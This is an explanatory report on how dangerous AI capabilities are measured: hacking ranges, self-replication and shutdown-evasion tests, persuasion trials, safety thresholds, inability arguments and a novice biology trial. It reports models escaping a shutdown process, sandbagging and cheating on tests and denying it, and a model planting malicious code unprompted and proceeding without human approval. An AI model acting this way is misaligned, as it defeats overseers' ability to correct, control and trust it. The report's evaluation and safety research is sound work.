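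*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, shows how much a simplified test can overstate a model's hacking ability. Many hacking tests let the model assume that its target has a weakness. Of the laboratory's 32 test environments, 17 contained one vulnerable machine and seven contained several machines, usually including some secure ones. A model passed an environment if at least one of its five attempts worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 59% of the single-machine environments and 37% of those with several machines, while Gemini 3 Pro passed 47% and 16%. The environments with several machines also required models to work out which machines were worth attacking, and many models wasted effort on secure ones.

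The remaining environments were five chains of machines and three targets behind defensive software. No model finished the longest chain. The results for the defended targets are unclear. Liu and colleagues write that every model failed on all three, but their table shows one success each for three models.

Combining several scores into one can hide a weakness. The *Behavioural Framework* estimates a model's ability to replicate from its success rates on sub-tasks such as finding its own files, copying them to another machine and starting them there. As an invented example, suppose a model succeeds at each of five sub-tasks 90% of the time. Its average is 90%, but if the failures are independent, it completes all five in only 59% of attempts. If it always fails at one sub-task and succeeds at the other four 90% of the time, its average is still 72%, even though it can never replicate.

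### Replication

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures replication with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations. They cover obtaining a model's weights, acquiring computing power, installing a copy of the model on it and keeping that copy running. Some tasks involve passing a bank's identity checks or renting cloud servers. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models had exceeded 60%.

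The models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. The tasks are simpler than their real counterparts, and a real system would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate, or that it would try to.

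Liu and colleagues came closer to testing whether an AI agent would decide to replicate, because nobody told it to. They told the agent that it was running a service on a group of servers and had to keep the service available. Meanwhile, an automatic process kept shutting down its running copies. Starting more copies in the same place helped only briefly because the process shut those down too, so the agent had to set up a separate copy that the process did not reach.

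Of the 21 model variants, mostly from 2025, 18 noticed the problem and set out to counter it in every run. Only seven completed the escape in any run, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70% of runs. Several others kept adding copies to the place where they were being shut down. Gemini 2.5 Flash started more than three copies in 80% of its runs but escaped in only 20%. A system like that could use a lot of computing power without becoming much harder to stop.

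In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research reported what it believed to be the first case of a model breaking into a machine and copying its own weights there. The copy then did the same to another machine. In October 2026 Anthropic published replication experiments on poorly secured household devices, such as television boxes. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that small models could manage the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence. An open model called GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in a simplified test that left out some of the security. Anthropic thought that small models might replicate by themselves by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

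The installation stage, where models did poorly in AISI's 2025 results, is therefore no longer a dependable obstacle. Persistence is harder to judge, because a test that ends when the new copy starts working can't show how long the copy would survive once people began looking for it. Loss of control depends on that survival at least as much as on making the first copy.

### Persuasion

Persuasion tests are expensive because they need human participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with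 an AI about a non-political topic.

To find people who could beat the models, the researchers held a tournament with 1,154 members of the public and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the topics and paid them to prepare. The best performers won up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
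|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the last row, 43 of the debaters came back and spent about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they included more facts in their messages, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance.

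The AI's lead came mostly from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did only as well as the coached group. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted persuasion. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants were bad at telling them apart.

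In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence. This matters for threat models because changing what people do is harder than changing what they say they believe, but giving away a few pence is very different from ignoring the alarms in a control room.

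The result suggests that, in the blackout scenario, how the model reaches the engineer may matter as much as its skill. A model that can flood a chat window with plausible technical claims has the advantage that the experiment measured. On the telephone it would have to speak at human speed, and it might do no better than a good human con artist. The participants were also strangers to their persuaders and had volunteered to talk, while an engineer might ask a colleague or check the instruments. Most of the AI's effect also wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This fading would hardly protect the engineer, whom the model needs to mislead for only an hour, but it matters for scenarios in which an AI has to keep the public's support for years.

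The evidence is mixed on whether an AI could exploit each person's particular weaknesses, as many takeover stories assume. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews one study in which messages tailored to people's personalities were significantly more persuasive, and a much larger one, by Hackenburg's group, in which personalisation had only a small effect.

### Whether abilities rise together

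Researchers can look for a common cause behind different abilities by comparing many models' scores on many tests. In *Observational Scaling Laws*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that three dimensions accounted for about 97% of the differences between models on standard benchmarks, and that the first behaved much like general ability. In a similar analysis in 2025, Epoch AI found that the next dimension after general ability separated out models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at mathematics and vision. It called this pattern "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

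These results partly support Yudkowsky and Soares. But a sample that runs from small old models to large new ones will show strong correlations, because the large ones are better at nearly everything. The correlations among the leading models, which matter most for catastrophic risk, could be much weaker. Standard benchmarks also mostly cover knowledge, mathematics and programming, so they provide very little evidence about whether models that are good at these are also good at deception or persuasion.

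The Shanghai laboratory's published scores allow a rough comparison between general ability and self-replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the first edition of its report, gives general benchmark results for the same 21 variants that later took the replication test. Their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, have a correlation of 0.64 with how often they started a new copy and 0.51 with how often they completed the escape (1 would be a perfect correlation). The science score therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how often they escaped.

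OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest science score, at 77.8%, and started a new copy in every run, but never escaped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning switched off, scored ten points lower on science and had the best escape rate. Two DeepSeek models had identical science scores, yet one escaped in half its runs and the other never did. Some of this may reflect propensity rather than ability, since a model that can copy itself but doesn't gets the same result as one that can't. In an earlier experiment, Liu and colleagues had noticed that models with explicit reasoning tended to be less inclined to replicate.

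Abilities can also improve over the same period and still be at very different levels. In AISI's tests, models had overtaken the institute's biology experts on open-ended questions in 2024, but by mid-2025 they could complete hour-long software tasks (measured by how long a person takes) only a little over 40% of the time. For a scenario that needs both biological knowledge and long independent work, the second ability was the bottleneck, so the biology scores were little help in predicting when the scenario would become possible.

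However, uneven capability profiles offer less protection than they seem to, because an attacker can give each task to the model that does it best. The risk then depends on the highest score among available models for each ability, and an attacker may be able to combine abilities before any single model has them all.

### From a score to a rule

AI companies turn test results into decisions through published safety frameworks. Twelve companies had one by the end of 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A framework names the risks the company watches and sets the thresholds. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body, compares four ways to set a threshold:

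- By computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger.
- By capability, which is a better guide but harder to measure.
- By outcome, where the company describes a specific harm and asks how far the model would help bring it about.
- By estimated risk, which is the most direct and the least reliable, for the reasons that make risk models so uncertain.

Most companies use capability thresholds for hacking. The table gives some of the thresholds in force in mid-February 2026, shortly before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

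| Company | A model reaches the threshold if it can |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person discover valuable new software weaknesses and automate their use |
| Anthropic | Significantly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive cyber attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help; or cause widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud |

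The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that words like "significantly" leave a lot to the company's judgement. It also notes that most frameworks focus on how AI helps people with little skill and generally ignore elite hacking groups, although those groups may be able to do the most damage. A model could give such a group the one ability it lacked and still stay below a threshold written for beginners.

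The companies also disagree about which abilities need a threshold. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It no longer tracks persuasion, and it lists autonomous replication only as a subject for research. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model that out-argues champion debaters could therefore trigger a review at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

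In September 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the higher of its two levels, for cybersecurity, and restricted access to the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic likewise made separate findings on biology and on AI research for Claude Opus 5.5. Judging each area separately makes it clear which safeguard is needed, but real attacks do not always stay within one area. AISI tested Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how the model planted malicious code in simulated software projects. The hacking worked partly through persuasion, as the model invented identities to deceive the developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

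### Several scores just below the line

None of the thresholds in the table adds up near misses in different areas. Suppose, with invented figures, that the regulator in the blackout example restricts any model that succeeds more than 60% of the time at breaking in, persuading or planning. If the three steps are independent, a model that succeeds 55% of the time at each would complete the whole blackout in about 17% of attempts, but the regulator would not restrict it. The regulator would restrict a model that succeeds 65% of the time at breaking in and 5% at each of the other two, although that model would complete the blackout only about once in 600 attempts.

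Some existing rules combine abilities to a limited degree. Meta's first threshold requires a complete break-in, so a model can reach it only if its skills work together. Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that understand their situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. In both cases the company chose the combination in advance, and a different combination would need its own threshold.

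The European Code of Practice has separate lists of capabilities (including hacking, manipulation, long-term planning, evading oversight, self-replication and automating AI research), propensities (such as power-seeking, disregard for the law and colluding with other AI systems), and affordances and other circumstances (such as access to tools, the amount of human oversight and the number of users). Companies that sign the Code must develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, and a scenario can draw on all three lists. They must define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may add propensities or estimates of risk. A company could therefore define a tier for a model that is fairly good at three things at once, but the Code does not require it to.

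A general rule would be hard to write. If any two middling scores were enough to trigger restrictions, they would apply to nearly every modern model. The rule would have to count only abilities that some threat model uses together, so it would miss any combination that nobody had thought of. The Shanghai laboratory's first edition partly follows this approach by basing its warning levels, or "yellow lines", on threat scenarios that specify an environment, a threat source and an enabling capability. But it reported results separately for each area. In July 2025, most models had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and none had crossed it for hacking or AI research.

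### Arguing from a missing ability

Developers can also use a conjunctive scenario to argue that a model is safe. If the scenario needs abilities A, B and C, a model that lacks C can't carry it out, however good it is at A and B. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) calls this an inability argument and treats it as one of the main ways to justify releasing an AI system.

The argument has several advantages. It doesn't require an estimate of how the abilities depend on one another, since the product is zero if any factor is zero. It also doesn't require knowledge of the model's propensities, because a model that can't break into anything will not cause a blackout even if it is disposed to. The developer can choose the necessary ability that is easiest to test. If the model lacks two necessary abilities, the second gives some protection against a mistake about the first.

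It is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. AISI normally runs each task ten times per model. If a model fails all ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, since a model with that rate would fail every run about one time in twenty. Even a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts, so a very unreliable ability is enough wherever a failed attempt takes little effort and alerts nobody.

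Testers may also fail to draw out a model's full abilities (under-elicitation). AISI found that giving a model better software for planning and using tools raised its success rate on a programming benchmark by almost 40% at the peak in late 2024. Until then, the best agent built this way on an older model had generally outperformed a newer model without the software. Someone could therefore give a released model abilities it lacked during testing, without retraining it. When Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest hacking test in December 2026, AISI warned that the result was "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports.

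Safety precautions can make under-elicitation worse. AISI used to give models internet access in some hacking tests, because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it tightened this access after its AI agents took action against real people during a test. The change was sensible, but if the new controls remove tools that an attacker would have, the scores may be too low.

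A model that recognises a test might fail it on purpose. Models can do this when researchers tell them to, sometimes subtly enough to evade automatic monitoring. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of earlier tests and found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, but it acknowledges that its method could miss a model that did so silently. In the Astra tests, AISI named the model's awareness of being in a simulation as the main limit on the results.

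Cheating also distorts scores. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in an AISI study cheated on hacking tasks and that most denied it when asked. Counting cheating as success probably makes a score too high, which is the safer error when arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If testers count all cheating as failure, the score may be too low, since finding unexpected ways around obstacles is part of hacking skill.

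An inability argument about hacking therefore also has to show that the model is unable or unlikely to hide its hacking skill. This is easy to believe about weak models, but it becomes less convincing as models get better at deception and situational awareness. The argument is therefore least reliable for models that are good at both, which are also the models people most need it for.

Even if perfect tests show that a model lacks C, a scenario that needs A, B and C may still be possible, because something else can take the place of C. A developer therefore has to rule out both C and its substitute. Replication shows how easily this happens. A company can guard its model's weights so well that the model cannot steal them, but the model may be able to install a different one. Palisade had Claude Opus 4.6 install an openly available model on the machines it broke into, and this worked 81% of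 the time. This is not strictly self-replication, but it would be enough for any scenario that only needs more AI systems working towards the same goal. Similarly, a model that cannot rent servers might use badly secured household devices like those in Anthropic's experiments, at least to run a small model.

The best candidate for C is therefore an ability that every known route requires and nothing else can replace. The two blackout routes that involved an AI system shared only one step, breaking into the grid's computers. A developer could once have based the whole argument on a model being poor at hacking. AISI's December results do not show that Astra could break into a real power grid, because the simulated network had no human defenders, but they make it much harder to assume that it couldn't.

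## Tests of whole chains, by models alone and by people using them

Small chances of failure add up, as they did over the five sub-tasks of replication, and more so in a longer task. Suppose a task has 32 independent steps, all of which must succeed. A model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time completes the whole task in about 52% of attempts (0.98³²). At 95% per step it completes about 19%, and at 90% about 3%. It would need about 99.7% per step to complete nine attempts in ten. Even high scores on separate steps are therefore a poor substitute for a whole-chain test, in which the model must carry out every step in sequence.

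### When a model can correct its mistakes

The calculation assumes that one failed step ends the attempt, but failed steps can often be retried. A programmer whose code won't run reads the error message and tries again. If a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time notices every failure and gets one more independent try, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and its chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 3% to about 72%. With two extra tries per step, its chance of completing them all would be about 97%.

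Extra tries help much less if the model fails for the same reason each time, such as lacking knowledge that the step requires. They don't help at all after an irreversible mistake. Suppose half of the model's failures set off an alarm that ends the attempt, while the other half do no damage and let it retry without limit. It would then complete only about 18% of attempts. In the blackout scenario, the break-in might allow many quiet retries, but an engineer who has caught the system in one lie will probably not believe the next. A test that leaves out alarms and human suspicion therefore makes a long chain look easier than it is.

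Models have become better at recovering from mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 with failed runs by a later model, and found that the later model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating it. But AI agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback on their actions or had to seek out information for themselves.

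### How long a task a model can complete

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model's ability to do long tasks by its time horizon. The 50% horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, where length is how long the task takes human experts. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. Neither horizon is the time the model itself spends working, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

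Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule that connects the two horizons. If a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task (again in human time), its success rate falls in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

success rate = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

Here t is the length of the task and T₅₀ is the model's 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so a model with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. Ord thought the rule would hold if long tasks consist of many subtasks, failing any subtask fails the whole task, and models are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

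The measured ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon has mostly been lower than Ord's rule predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Across the models in METR's original paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, METR put the 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes and the 50% horizon at at least 16 hours, a ratio of at most 0.19. Ord's rule would have predicted an 80% horizon of more than five hours.

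One possible explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's later conclusion that their failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". But the ratio would also be low if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's success rate halves with every hour of task length on half of all tasks, and with every 16 hours on the other half. It would complete about 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate would predict a fall from 45% to 20%. The model would seem to become more reliable during long tasks because most of the long tasks it completes are the easier kind, even though its failure rate stays constant within each task.

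Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these explanations. METR found that GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Differences between tasks therefore explain much of the variation in its success. Zhao analysed METR's repeated runs and found no model whose failure rate clearly declined within a task. For some models the rate seemed to rise, but that result depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data.

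A 50% success rate could mean that each attack has an even chance of working, or that the model always succeeds against half of all targets and always fails against the rest. In the second case, an attacker who has found one suitable target can expect the same attack to work on others like it, but someone who needs to hit one particular power grid may fail no matter how many times they try.

METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it gives only a lower bound for Mythos Preview. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with a clear goal that a computer can check. A horizon of 16 hours is therefore no evidence that a model could spend 16 hours deceiving the staff of a control room. The people whose times METR uses also knew little about the project beforehand, so someone already familiar with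 the work might need much less time.

The horizons also give little information about plans that leave almost no room for failure. By Ord's rule, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more tasks, mostly very short ones.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a whole-chain test called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company's network. The model starts with access to the network and must move from machine to machine using various hacking skills, then take data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the test's 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that the steps are grouped into nine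 milestones, and that software condenses the model's record of its work so that it can continue for up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of its ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Mythos Preview from later in its development completed six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed three, although Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had earlier reported two. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be luck.

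These results can be used to check the compounding rule. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, an average of 16 steps would correspond to a success rate of about 95% per step, and Opus 4.6 should have finished about one attempt in five. It finished none. That could be chance, but it is also consistent with a few late steps being much harder than the rest, in which case a model can repeatedly get halfway without being close to finishing.

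AISI also has a shorter range (a simulated network for practising attacks) called Cooling Tower, which represents an attack on an industrial control system and is therefore closer to the blackout scenario. The newer Mythos checkpoint was the first model to complete its seven steps, but did so in only three of ten attempts. The first Mythos checkpoint got stuck on the ordinary computer network in front of the industrial part and never reached it. If the steps within each range were independent and equally difficult, the newer checkpoint's results would imply a success rate of about 98% per step on The Last Ones but only about 84% on Cooling Tower. The number of steps in a threat model is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty, since one author may count as a single step what another counts as five.

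The same AISI tests included a set of separate hacking tasks, the six longest of which would each take an expert eight to 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and so did GPT-5.5 once AISI removed a token limit. Yet GPT-5.5 completed the whole chain, The Last Ones, in only three of ten attempts. Near-perfect scores on long single tasks thus did not mean that a model could complete the chain reliably, although the models with those scores were the first to complete it at all.

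Some attempts may have failed only because they ran out of tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and expected it to do better with a larger budget. A richer attacker could pay for more tokens, or start again if the first failure hadn't alerted anyone.

The Last Ones has no defenders and lacks security software that a well-protected company would use, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks once someone had given it access. Some researchers have started adding defenders to such tests, such as the AI agent that defends the network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026).

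### A harder network, still without guards

AISI's next results came from a tougher range, Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI designed it with the American security company SpecterOps. It represents a company that does sensitive research, with three separate sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automatic protection on its machines. Unlike in The Last Ones, the builders left no route through the network for the model to find.

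Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With only 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be as low as 78% (at 95% confidence), but even that is far better than any earlier result on The Last Ones, which is an easier network. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security also reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The models had to recover from wrong guesses to finish, so simple compounding is a bad model of how they worked.

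A configuration error made the start easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so the runs provide little evidence about that first stage. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one important Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. No security team, human or AI, watched the network, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. It added that the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones.

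Zero Energy does not measure how defenders would affect an attack. How much this matters depends on how quickly they would respond. A team that takes two days to investigate an alarm would usually be too late to stop a 15-hour attack, but a system that isolates a suspicious machine within minutes could end it at an early step.

A model that completes every run of one chain can still fail at other tasks in the same field. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that GPT-6 Astra failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges in another hacking test, and solved none in the most difficult group. A chain that included one of these unsolved challenges could still stop the model.

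Epoch AI reports that some sceptics of the results on simulated networks pointed out that no cyber catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5, even though it matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it can't show that the model lacks the ability. Safeguards, defenders or a shortage of people with a motive could each explain the absence of a catastrophe.

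### Which step is worth speeding up

A whole-chain test can show that an attack is possible without showing which step had previously prevented it. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind looked for those steps in attacks that people already carry out. They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyber attacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack. They divided each into stages, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's final goal. For every stage, they considered how much time, labour and specialist knowledge an attacker needs, and how hard it is to repeat the work against more targets. The bottlenecks are the stages that are most demanding by these measures.

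A simple calculation shows why only those stages make much difference. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of work: five to choose a target, 80 to find a usable weakness and 15 for everything else. An AI system that chooses the target instantly reduces the total by 5%, while one that halves the time spent looking for weaknesses reduces it by 40%. If AI cuts that search from 80 hours to eight, the total falls to 28 hours, and the 15 hours of other work become the new bottleneck, at more than half of the total. A test that still concentrates on finding weaknesses would then measure the wrong stage.

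A stage can be hard for reasons other than the time it takes. A beginner may be unable to complete a stage that needs expert knowledge, however long they spend on it, so the results of a bottleneck analysis depend on who is attacking, as uplift does.

Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 50 new challenges aimed at the bottlenecks they had found. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of them: both trivial ones, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that the model could not carry out an attack from beginning to end. Given AISI's 2026 results, that conclusion no longer describes the best models. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that tests had mostly covered finding and exploiting weaknesses, with too little on avoiding detection and keeping access once inside. That still matters, because a simulated network without defenders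 doesn't test those abilities.

### An attack that nobody requested

In all the tests described so far, the model was told to attack, but in AISI's simulation of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra planted malicious code in software projects without being told to attack them. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that the model sometimes asked for permission and went ahead without receiving human approval.

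These percentages measure ability and propensity together, because the model had to begin an attack that nobody wanted and then succeed at it:

rate of completed attacks = chance that the model tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

With invented figures, a model that tries in 40% of runs and succeeds in 73% of those would succeed in 29.2% of all runs, the same as a model that always tries but succeeds 29.2% of the time. If both became perfect hackers but tried no more often, the first would succeed in 40% of runs and the second in all of them. Training that made a model respect the limits of its task would help in both cases, but in the first it would have to correct a tendency that appears only some of the time and that a few tests could easily miss.

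Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's, and greater ability could account for the whole difference. Astra is a much better hacker, as Zero Energy later confirmed. OpenAI's tests also give some reason to doubt that Astra is more inclined to misbehave in general. OpenAI says that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. But Astra could still be less careful than Sol when looking for weaknesses in software. To separate ability from inclination, testers would have to count the attacks each model began as well as those it completed.

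A model that became better behaved but much more capable could do more unrequested damage than its predecessor. For example, if it attempted attacks half as often but succeeded five times as often per attempt, it would complete two and a half times as many.

### Novices in a laboratory

These simulations run entirely on computers, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker on Zero Energy. For biological weapons, the usual concern is a person who does physical work on a model's advice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much such advice helps in a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had hardly any laboratory experience. The participants worked alone in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-seven of them could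 use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models' safety filters were off, so any lack of benefit was not due to the filters.

The five tasks together represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories use to carry genes. The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) did so.

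Too few people in either group succeeded for this to be strong evidence that AI made no difference. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rates they found, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

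Results on the separate tasks were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further on average, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all five tasks after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit. A much larger one is unlikely for these models and users, and there may be no benefit.

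In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters had overestimated how many novices would succeed, both with and without AI. They expected AI to more than double the success rate, from 12% to 27%. Risk models that rely on experts' estimates for each step could contain errors of this size.

### From knowledge to physical work

The models in the trial already outperformed experts on some written biology tests. This probably helped so little because experts write the questions in such tests, using the right terms and including the relevant facts. A novice may not know what to ask, and may not recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells than those who used them less. About 40% of those with AI never gave a model a picture of their work, which might have allowed it to identify a problem they could not describe.

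Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to put into words and that written questions don't measure, such as keeping a sample sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Watching someone do the work may teach such skills better than reading instructions.

The DNA task shows the bottleneck problem in practice. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than the others did. But the rest of the task depended on requesting the correct materials, and both groups did that about equally often, because the models frequently suggested wrong sequences and supplies. Across the study, participants with AI got further through the intermediate steps but completed the three central tasks no more often. This would fit with the models helping least where the work was hardest, although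 the numbers are too small to be sure.

The trial does not show what models of late 2026 could do for a novice. For most of the eight weeks, participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available only in the last two weeks or so. Hong and colleagues note that newer models specialising in biology make fewer mistakes in analysing sequences, which could remove one obstacle in the DNA task. People are also getting more practice with AI than the four hours of training the participants received. A model that does much better on written tests might still do little for someone who keeps contaminating their samples, unless it can watch and correct them as they work.

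The trial was also easier than a real attempt. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and split it into separate tasks that participants did not have to combine. Someone acting alone would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the steps without attracting attention. The trial may therefore overstate how often a novice would complete the whole chain in practice, even though it may understate how much current models help with individual tasks.

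## Developers' measurements of AI doing AI research

Results like those of the laboratory trial go out of date as models improve, and they could do so faster if AI research is automated, meaning that AI systems do the work of building better ones. As Bostrom suggested, skill at AI research can produce the other abilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that this automation might bring dangerous capabilities sooner, and that people might not understand what is happening quickly enough to respond.

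Suppose the regulator in the blackout example tests the leading models once a year. If AI progress doubles in speed, two years' worth of progress at the old rate would happen between tests. The regulator would have to test every six months to stay as well informed as before.

### When the loop sustains itself

In the feedback loop, researchers use AI to help find better algorithms, which let them train a model to the same level with less computing power. Those algorithms make the next model more capable, even on the same computers. That model then helps more with research, so the next improvements come sooner.

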